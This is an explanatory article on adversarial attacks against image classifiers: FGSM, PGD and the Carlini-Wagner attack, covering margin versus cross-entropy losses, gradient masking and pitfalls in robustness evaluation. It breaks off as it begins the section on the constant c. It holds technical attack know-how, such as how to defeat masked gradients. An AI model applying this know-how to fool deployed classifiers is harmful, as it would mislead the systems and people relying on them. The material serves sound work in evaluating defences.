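# The Carlini-Wagner attack and its use in testing defences against adversarial examples

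## Background: adversarial examples and the attacks FGSM and PGD

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a method for finding the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, give a wrong answer. Researchers who propose a defence commonly run the attack, or a variant that goes by its name, against their own model and report how often the model still answers correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced the attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to test a defence called defensive distillation, and hoped that later researchers would adopt the attack as a benchmark.

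An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each pixel of a photograph by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image encoding, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, put the photograph in a different class. A defence is any change to a model or its training that should make such examples rarer.

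### Logits, loss and distance

An image classifier takes a list $x$ of pixel values, here always between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02.

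Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$, so $L(x,y) = -\log F(x)_y$. In the example, the loss is about 0.07 if the first class is correct and about 4.1 if the third is. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while a gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Both use backpropagation to compute the gradient.

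Most papers measure how much an image has been changed with one of three distances between the original and the changed version. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker changes only two pixels, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is 0.5 and the L-infinity distance is 0.4. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which distance is best, and note that none of them matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. A result under one distance does not carry over to another, because a small L-infinity distance allows every pixel to change, while a small L0 distance allows drastic changes to a few pixels.

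Attacks also differ in the attacker's knowledge and goal. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing defences in the white-box setting by default, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen in advance, such as making the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Targeted attacks are harder, so resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defence.

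### Why a failed attack proves little

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack with a stated budget. The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the maximum size of the perturbation in a given norm. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, common for small colour photographs, lets each colour value move up or down by up to eight of its 255 steps.

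Robust accuracy measured with an attack is biased upward. The true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no misclassified input lies within the perturbation budget, but an attack registers only the misclassified inputs it finds. If such inputs exist for 80 images in 100 and the attack finds them for only 30, the measured robust accuracy is 70% and the true figure is 20%. A better attack can lower the measured figure but never push it below the true one, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robustness. As Carlini and Wagner point out, this bound may be useless when the attack is weak and fails often.

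Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason. Most defence papers rely on attacks as evidence of robustness. Mathematical proof can supply a lower bound on robustness for particular inputs, which attacks cannot, but in 2019 the provable methods mostly worked on networks designed for the purpose, and often certified far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have.

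Ordinary testing is likely to miss very rare failures, and an adversary needs only one. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that fails once in a billion random trials with one that never fails. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference.

Attacks can also fail because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows gradients has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues recovered usable gradients from defences of this type by running the model as it is, then computing the gradient as if the non-differentiable step returned its input unchanged.

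They also list signs of masked gradients. A black-box attack should not do better than a white-box one, which has strictly more information. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none. And with an unlimited budget every attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole image. Simple arithmetic shows that some published results fail this last check. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mention a defence whose designers reported 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7, although a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey.

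*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents six automatic tests for attacks that have gone wrong. It warns that even if an attack passes all six, a stronger attack may still lower the defence's score. The paper compares this to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

### Errors within a budget, or the distance to the nearest error

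Researchers put one of two questions to a model. They can fix a budget and look for any error inside it, which in practice means making the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(x', y)$$

Or they can leave the budget open and look for the closest input that the model gets wrong, where $C(x')$ is the class the model assigns to $x'$:

$$\min_{x' :\, C(x') \ne y} D(x, x')$$

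*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than a hundred attack implementations, sorts attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families. FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, while the Carlini-Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack.

A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy as a percentage at one value of $\epsilon$, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for every image. These distances can be converted into percentages. Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds errors for five images at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09. At a budget of 0.03, three of the five images have no error within the budget, so robust accuracy is 60%. At 0.06 it is 20%. One run therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. With a fixed-budget attack, the simple way to draw the same curve is to run the attack again at each budget. But a researcher who cares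 about only one budget doesn't need the exact distances, and searching for them takes computation.

Both kinds of result have the bias described above. A distance measured with an attack is the distance to the nearest misclassified input the attack found, and a nearer one may exist.

### FGSM: one signed step

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the simplest fixed-budget attack in common use. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of that sign:

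$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because the loss is roughly linear over a short distance. If $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the change to that pixel, the loss rises by about $\sum_i g_i \eta_i$. No $\eta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, so the sum is largest when every pixel changes by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Even where the gradient is tiny, the full change raises the loss slightly, and it doesn't increase the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any pixel.

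Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the signed step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. For a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 0.25, each pixel contributes 0.0025 on average and the total shift is 1.96. With the same budget and average weight size, the total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

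For a linear classifier, no perturbation of the same L-infinity size does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on FGSM images with a budget of 0.25. Neural networks are not linear overall, but a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, still misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images of digits at the same budget.

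FGSM took little enough computation to run during training, which made it practical to train a model on adversarial examples generated along the way, a method called adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original image and the loss on its FGSM version. The error rate of their maxout network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the allowed perturbation was large, networks trained on FGSM examples fit the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to an attack that takes several steps.

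Carlini and Wagner described FGSM as "designed to be fast, rather than optimal". Carlini and colleagues later advised researchers never to use it as the only attack in an evaluation.

### PGD: many small steps and a projection

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces FGSM's single long step with many short ones and computes a fresh gradient before each. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues proposed an iterated version of FGSM in 2016. The form that Mądry and colleagues made standard differs mainly in starting from a random point. For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows:

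1. Pick a random start inside the budget: $x^0 = x + u$, with each $u_i$ drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Take a signed step of size $\alpha$, which is smaller than $\epsilon$: $\tilde{x} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))$.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region. Any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to the limit, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 goes back to 0 or 1: $x^{t+1}_i = \min\big(\max(\tilde{x}_i,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; 0),\; x_i+\epsilon,\; 1\big)$.
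4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Restart from new random points if the computing budget allows. An image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails.

The loss in step 2 is normally cross-entropy. Any other loss can take its place, including the margin loss, which compares logits directly.

An image of two pixels is enough to show why the small steps matter. Let both pixels start at 0.50, with $\epsilon = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, so that each pixel must stay between 0.40 and 0.60. There are two classes. If $u$ and $v$ are the changes to the first and second pixel, let the wrong class's logit exceed the right one's by

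$$-1 + 10u + 2v - 50uv$$

The model misclassifies the input when this lead is positive. With two classes, cross-entropy increases exactly when the lead increases, so its gradient has the same sign as $10 - 50v$ for the first pixel and $2 - 50u$ for the second.

| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Lead of wrong class | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.31 |
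| FGSM result | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
| PGD, random start | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.79 | 0.37 |
| PGD, step 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.49 |
| PGD, step 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| PGD, step 3 before projection | 0.64 | 0.47 | outside the budget | |
| PGD, step 3 after projection | 0.60 | 0.47 | +0.09 | 0.74 |

At the original image, the loss gradient is positive for both pixels, so FGSM raises both to 0.60. This increases the loss, but the model still classifies the image correctly. PGD also begins by raising both pixels. Once the first has moved by more than 0.04, the gradient for the second becomes negative, so PGD starts lowering the second. The third step raises the first pixel to 0.64, the projection returns it to 0.60, and the result is an adversarial example.

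The starting point also matters. From 0.43 and 0.59, another valid random start, three steps reach 0.55 and 0.60, where the wrong class trails by 0.55. The attack needs six steps to produce an error from this start, so someone who ran three steps from it alone would have recorded the image as robust.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for training as well as for testing. They wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts, in which $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data:

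$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

In adversarial training, PGD approximates the inner maximum, which is the highest loss a permitted perturbation can cause, and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the model on it. This guarantee depends on how closely PGD approximates that maximum. To check the approximation, Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses for any one image clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

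### How far the result depends on the settings

Mądry and colleagues tested their PGD-trained networks with several versions of the attack. One network classified MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the other CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. (Their tables also have rows labelled CW, which record PGD with a different loss.)

| Attack | Steps | Starts | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
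|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD | 7 | 1 | – | 50.0% |
| PGD | 20 | 1 | – | 45.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% | – |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% | – |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% | – |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% | – |

On MNIST, the longer run lowers accuracy from 93.2% by 1.4 percentage points, the extra starts by 2.8, and both together by 3.9. Together they raise the attack's success rate from 6.8% to 10.7%, an increase of more than half, on the same network at the same budget. The comparison between steps and starts is uneven, since 20 runs of 40 steps need 800 gradient computations and one run of 100 steps needs 100. On CIFAR-10, the drop from 50.0% to 45.8% comes from steps alone. Each step moved a colour value by 2 units out of 255, so seven steps cover at most 14 units, and a value that starts at one end of the 16-unit permitted range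 cannot reach the other.

Restarts make PGD more effective, which seems slightly at odds with the finding that all starts end at similar losses. Both are probably true, because a small difference in loss can determine whether the model misclassifies an image that lies close to the decision boundary.

The relative importance of steps and restarts varies from model to model. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a robust accuracy of 57.4% for a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial pre-training. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered it only to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. He used 1,000 test images, so chance alone could shift that figure by a point or two, but probably not by more than four.

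Those models lost a few points under heavier attack, but a weaker defence can lose all its accuracy. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks whose designers had reported 48.4% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. PGD reduced this to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack three times for each image lowered accuracy to 7%. The evaluators then switched to an attack that starts at a misclassified image far from the original and moves closer along the boundary between right and wrong answers, and accuracy fell to 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack improves, and the PGD attack would have passed this test at 250 steps. The test shows that more steps won't help PGD, but there may still be errors that PGD cannot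 find.

A poorly chosen step size can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a small neural network for detecting network intrusions and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30. FGSM reduced the average to 0.713. Ten steps of PGD reduced it only to 0.761 at a step size of 0.01, but to 0.679 at a step size of 0.05. With the smaller step size, PGD therefore looked weaker than the single-step attack it is supposed to improve on. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute this to the projection at small budgets, which is doubtful, because projection leaves a point on the edge of the permitted region and not short of it. The small step size is a better explanation, since ten steps of 0.01 move an input by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget.

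Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used Python libraries returned the last point of the run, even when only an earlier point had fooled the model. Cinà and colleagues also got significantly different results from different implementations of the same attack. Pintor and colleagues cite two published defences whose designers had tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues suggest that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and cite earlier work in which at least 10 random starts proved effective.

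*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) examines the intermediate steps of PGD as well as its final result. Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, in three ways: on ordinary images, on PGD examples with a budget of 0.1, and on PGD examples with a budget of 0.2. Durgule tested each version against PGD with 20 steps, a step size of a quarter of the budget, and three random starts. The ordinarily trained network got none of the 10,000 test images right at either budget. The network trained at 0.1 got 72.98% right at a budget of 0.1 and 8.35% at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 got 75.26% right at 0.1 and 68.24% at 0.2.

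Durgule also recorded the loss at every step for 3,000 images per network. The loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were similar, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. Because the networks' robust accuracies differ by 60 points at a budget of 0.2, Durgule concludes that such curves are a poor guide to robustness. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points and similar curves are to be expected. The number of steps before the first error separated the three networks more clearly. The ordinary network typically failed at the first step, while the network trained at 0.2 still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps.

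Durgule kept the number of steps and restarts fixed, so we cannot tell from the study how much either matters. Durgule takes the loss levelling off before step 20 as a sign that 20 steps were enough, but the ensemble's accuracy had also levelled off, at 10%, before a different attack reduced it to zero. The firmest result is that doubling the budget cut a network's robust accuracy from 73% to 8%, so Durgule asks researchers to report their attack settings in full.

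## The loss function: comparing logits instead of probabilities

PGD can follow any loss, and the choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps or restarts. Carlini and Wagner built their attack on a loss that compares logits directly, and other researchers later put the same comparison into PGD. They call it the margin loss or the CW loss. For an untargeted attack on an image of class $y$ it is

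$$M(x') = \max_{i \ne y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y$$

The first term is the score of the strongest wrong class and the second is the score of the correct class. $M$ is therefore the wrong class's lead, which is positive exactly when the model errs. With logits of 10, 8 and 1, correct class first, $M$ is −2. The targeted form compares the target class $t$ with all the others:

$$M_t(x') = Z(x')_t - \max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i$$

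This is positive exactly when the model outputs the target. If the target is the third class in the example, $M_t$ is −9.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises its loss, so the sign flips:

$$f(x') = \max\big(-M_t(x'),\, -\kappa\big) = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The attack looks for the image $x'$ that minimises $D(x,x') + c \cdot f(x')$, where $D$ is the distance from the original image $x$ and the constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term. The attack finds $c$ by a search. The function $f$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, until the target leads by $\kappa$ (kappa, zero or more). Beyond that point $f$ stays at $-\kappa$, and the attack can lower the sum only by shrinking the perturbation.

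Carlini and Wagner used only the targeted form. They regarded an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. Later papers either write the untargeted loss as $\max(-M(x'), -\kappa)$, as *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) does, or drop $\kappa$ and maximise $M$. The signs are easy to get wrong. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) print the targeted loss with its two logit terms swapped, so minimising it would push an image away from the target.

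### How the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

Write $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is then

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\big(\nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_y\big)$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum with one term for each wrong class. Each term points in the direction that raises that class's logit relative to the correct one, and is weighted by that class's probability. The weights add up to $1 - p_y$, so the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer. The gradient of the margin loss is $\nabla Z_j - \nabla Z_y$, where $j$ is the wrong class with the largest logit, and its weight is always 1.

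Multiplying every logit by the same number greater than 1 leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes it more confident. The table shows this for the logits from the example.

| Logits, correct class first | $1 - p_y$ | Margin loss | Weight in the margin gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 1 | 0.12 | −2 | 1 |
| 100, 80, 10 | 0.000000002 | −20 | 1 |
| 1000, 800, 100 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | −200 | 1 |

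In the last row, the exact value of $1 - p_y$ is about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number the 32-bit format can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero.

A small gradient alone would do little harm to an L-infinity attack, because a signed step ignores the gradient's size. But rounding can turn small parts of the gradient into zero. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so in the second row a program that computes $p_y$ and then subtracts 1 gets exactly zero. The correct class's logit then contributes nothing to the gradient, though the runner-up's still does. In the third row the whole gradient is zero, so PGD stays where it started.

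Mahmood and colleagues found this in undefended networks that they had trained to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. For one test image, an artificial mark close to the border between filled and blank, a residual network called ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class is then about $3 \times 10^{-43}$, which is too small for the 32-bit format to hold at full precision, and both it and the gradient came out as zero. A similar image had logits of 18.5 and −18.1 and kept a usable gradient. When the network had trained only on clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, all 1,000 test bubbles gave a zero gradient at the first step of PGD.

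The researchers then attacked this network with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. With cross-entropy, robust accuracy was 100% even at an L-infinity budget of 255/255, which allows the attack to replace the whole image. With the margin loss, it was 92.1% at 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and 0% at the full budget. Both losses left accuracy at 100% up to 8/255, so the masking mattered only at larger budgets. On a second ResNet-20, whose training data included ambiguous marks, the masking mattered at every budget. Accuracy with cross-entropy rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255, although a larger budget should never help the defender. The margin loss reduced accuracy to 0% at every budget.

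Because these ballot classifiers have only two classes, both losses would give the same signed steps in exact arithmetic, as in the two-pixel example. The gap between the two results must therefore come from rounding. A linear support vector machine, which showed no zero gradients on these bubbles, had the same robust accuracy under both losses at every budget.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports the same kind of failure for an image transformer. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy could not reduce the model's accuracy to zero at the full budget, even after extensive tuning, so the researchers switched to the margin loss. Both ballot papers call this a modified DLR loss, after the DLR loss, which is a rescaled version of the margin.

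Rescaling the logits can also make attacks that use cross-entropy more effective. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 defence by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack achieved little. They then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 before computing the loss, and this alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

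### A higher loss without an error

Besides the rounding problem, cross-entropy has another flaw. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with three or more classes, cross-entropy can be highest at an input that the model classifies correctly. For example, an attack on a ten-class model might have two inputs, A and B, within its budget. At A, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. At B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class almost all of the remaining 0.51.

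| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | correct | wrong |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Margin loss | −0.10 | +0.04 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose A, so the image would be counted as robust, whereas an attack that maximises the margin loss would choose B. Cross-entropy depends only on the correct class's probability, which can be very low and still be the highest of any class.

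Robey and colleagues also prove that if the highest margin loss within the budget is positive, the input that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise no adversarial example exists within the budget. A gradient attack may miss this maximum, however. The strongest wrong class can also change from one step to the next, which abruptly changes the direction of the gradient. Their own attack avoids this problem but needs a separate run for each wrong class. Each run maximises that class's lead, and the attack keeps the best result.

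*Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which studies ways of combining the outputs of several models, prefers the margin loss inside PGD because this loss concentrates on the two most likely classes. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, so its gradient is spread over many wrong classes when their probabilities are similar. The paper's claim that cross-entropy penalises all classes equally is therefore not quite right.

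The effect of the choice of loss depends on the model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD with several losses against 15 CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of 8/255. On 11 of them, the margin loss gave a robust accuracy between 0.8 and 2.7 percentage points lower than cross-entropy did. On another, apparently the defence that Croce and Hein had rescaled, accuracy was 79.1% with cross-entropy and 40.1% with the margin loss. The margin loss was weaker by up to one point on the remaining three, and slightly weaker on all five MNIST models in the study. A researcher who has enough compute should therefore run both.

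Yu and colleagues attribute the failures of cross-entropy to floating-point error. They tested a version of cross-entropy that divides the logits by the gap between the two highest before each step. It reduced the 79.1% model's accuracy to 40.2% and beat the margin loss on all the other models. Floating-point error is a convincing explanation for the 79.1% model but a less certain one for the others, because dividing the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

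The gradients of the two losses also differ in how much their size varies. For one defence, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that PGD at a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with the margin loss. The size of the cross-entropy gradient varied by several orders of magnitude, while the margin gradient tended to stay within one order of magnitude. The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a gradient of steady size because it adds its loss to a distance, and the balance between the two terms depends on the size of their gradients.

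### The comparison of seven losses

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss by experiment. They tried seven losses, numbered $f_1$ to $f_7$, in the same minimum-norm attack on 1,000 MNIST instances, with a fresh search for $c$ each time. For average-case results, they picked the target class at random from the wrong classes. For worst-case results, they attacked every wrong class and kept the result for the hardest one. The table gives the results with their change of variables, a substitution that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The mean L2 distance is calculated over successful attacks only.

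| Loss the attack minimises | Average-case distance | Average-case success | Worst-case distance | Worst-case success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| $f_2$: highest other probability minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| $f_3$: a smoothed version of $f_2$ | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| $f_4$: shortfall of the target's probability below one half | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
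| $f_5$: a logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| $f_6$: highest other logit minus the target's, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| $f_7$: a smoothed version of $f_6$ | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

Carlini and Wagner chose $f_6$, their final loss with $\kappa$ set to zero. Attacks using it needed a 20% smaller change than those using cross-entropy in the average case and a 22% smaller one in the worst case. The mean distance for $f_2$ was even lower, at 3.22, but it covers only the 44% of attacks that worked, which were presumably the easy ones. In the worst case, $f_2$ succeeded even less often and its mean distance fell to 2.93, although the targets were harder.

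The clearest comparison is between $f_2$ and $f_6$, which differ only in that $f_2$ uses probabilities and $f_6$ uses logits. When the network classifies a digit confidently, the target class's probability is close to 0 and the correct class's is close to 1. Softmax is nearly flat there, so small changes to the image hardly affect either probability, and an attack using $f_2$ often fails to make any initial progress.

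Carlini and Wagner attribute the poor results of $f_1$ and $f_4$ to the trade-off constant $c$. Moving the image a small distance raises the distance term by that amount and lowers the other term by about $c$ times the gradient of the loss times that amount. The attack therefore leaves the original image only if $c$ is larger than 1 divided by the size of the gradient. For $f_1$, they measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so the attack needs a $c$ of about a million to start moving but only 2 near the end. With $c$ at a million, the distance term has almost no effect, so the search moves in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest and ends at an adversarial example further away than necessary. With a smaller $c$, it stays stuck at the start. For $f_4$, they had to use an average $c$ of $10^6$.

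Logits change much more evenly than probabilities. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version for the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. As a logit rises steadily, the corresponding probability follows an S-shaped curve whose slope grows exponentially near the bottom. The slope is about $2^{-20}$ when the target trails by 14 logits and about $2^{-10}$, a thousand times steeper, when it trails by 7. The slope of the margin loss stays roughly the same over the whole distance, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

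This explanation fits $f_4$ better than $f_1$. A targeted attack would normally minimise $-\log F(x')_t$, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the logits is near its largest at the start, when the target's probability is close to zero. A loss on the correct class's probability would start with a tiny gradient, because its gradient contains the factor $1 - p_y$. It is unclear from the paper's formulas which loss the attack used. As printed, $f_1$ would make the target less likely when minimised, and $f_5$ takes the logarithm of a negative number. If $f_5$ was meant to be $-\log(2F(x')_t)$, it is targeted cross-entropy plus a constant. Its average distance was only 3% above that of $f_6$. The experiment is thus strong evidence against subtracting raw probabilities and weaker evidence against targeted cross-entropy.

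### Confidence and transfer

With $\kappa$ at zero, the attack stops increasing the target's logit relative to the others once it equals the highest of them. The resulting image lies almost on the decision boundary, which is where a search for the smallest change should end. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack continues until the target's logit is ahead. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes $\kappa$ as the smallest lead the attacker will accept. A lead of $\kappa$ logits makes the target $e^\kappa$ times as probable as the runner-up, or about 148 times as probable when $\kappa$ is 5.

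An attacker may want such a lead to fool a different model. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. A black-box attacker can therefore attack a substitute model and send the resulting images to the real target. But two models rarely have exactly the same decision boundaries, so an image that barely crosses one model's boundary may still be on the correct side of the other's.

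Carlini and Wagner tested transfer with two undefended MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training set. They attacked one network with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40 and ran the resulting images through the other. The share of images that fooled the second network rose linearly as $\kappa$ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. The two networks had the same architecture and were trained on similar data, which probably makes transfer easier than it would be for a real attacker.

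*TREND* (2020), a study of transfer between models, found the same pattern. Images from the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack transferred poorly at $\kappa = 0$, worse than images from PGD, but they transferred better at $\kappa = 30$. The higher setting also made the perturbations larger in both the L2 and L-infinity norms. A distance measured with a positive $\kappa$ therefore doesn't estimate the distance to the nearest error, and it isn't comparable with one measured at zero.

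Targeted cross-entropy has no such setting, and its gradient fades once the attack has succeeded. When the target leads by 10 logits, its probability is within about 0.00005 of 1, and the gradient is scaled by that small difference. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) observes that the target's lead grows quickly at first under this loss and then stalls, and argues that the stall limits how well targeted examples transfer. The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss stays at full strength until the lead reaches $\kappa$.

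### What changes when the logits are rescaled

The margin loss also has a weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the logits. In the table of rescaled logits, its value went from −2 to −20 to −200 although the model's decisions stayed the same. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect on the sum as multiplying $c$ by 100, so a value of $c$ that works for one model may be far too large or too small for another, and the attack has to search for a new one.

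The meaning of $\kappa$ also depends on the scale of a model's logits. If a network's logits become ten times larger, a lead of 20 is equivalent to a lead of 2 before the change. The value of 20 at which transfer levelled off is therefore specific to those two MNIST networks.

PGD with signed steps is less sensitive, because multiplying the gradient by a positive factor does not change the sign of any entry. But Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient of the margin loss too, for instance by making its entries so small that they round to zero. Their DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so any common factor cancels. This requires at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues had to drop the division for their two-class ballots, where the plain margin worked.

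## The trade-off constant c and the search for the smallest change

For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model output $t$. Written as an optimisation problem, this is

$$\min_{\delta}\; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

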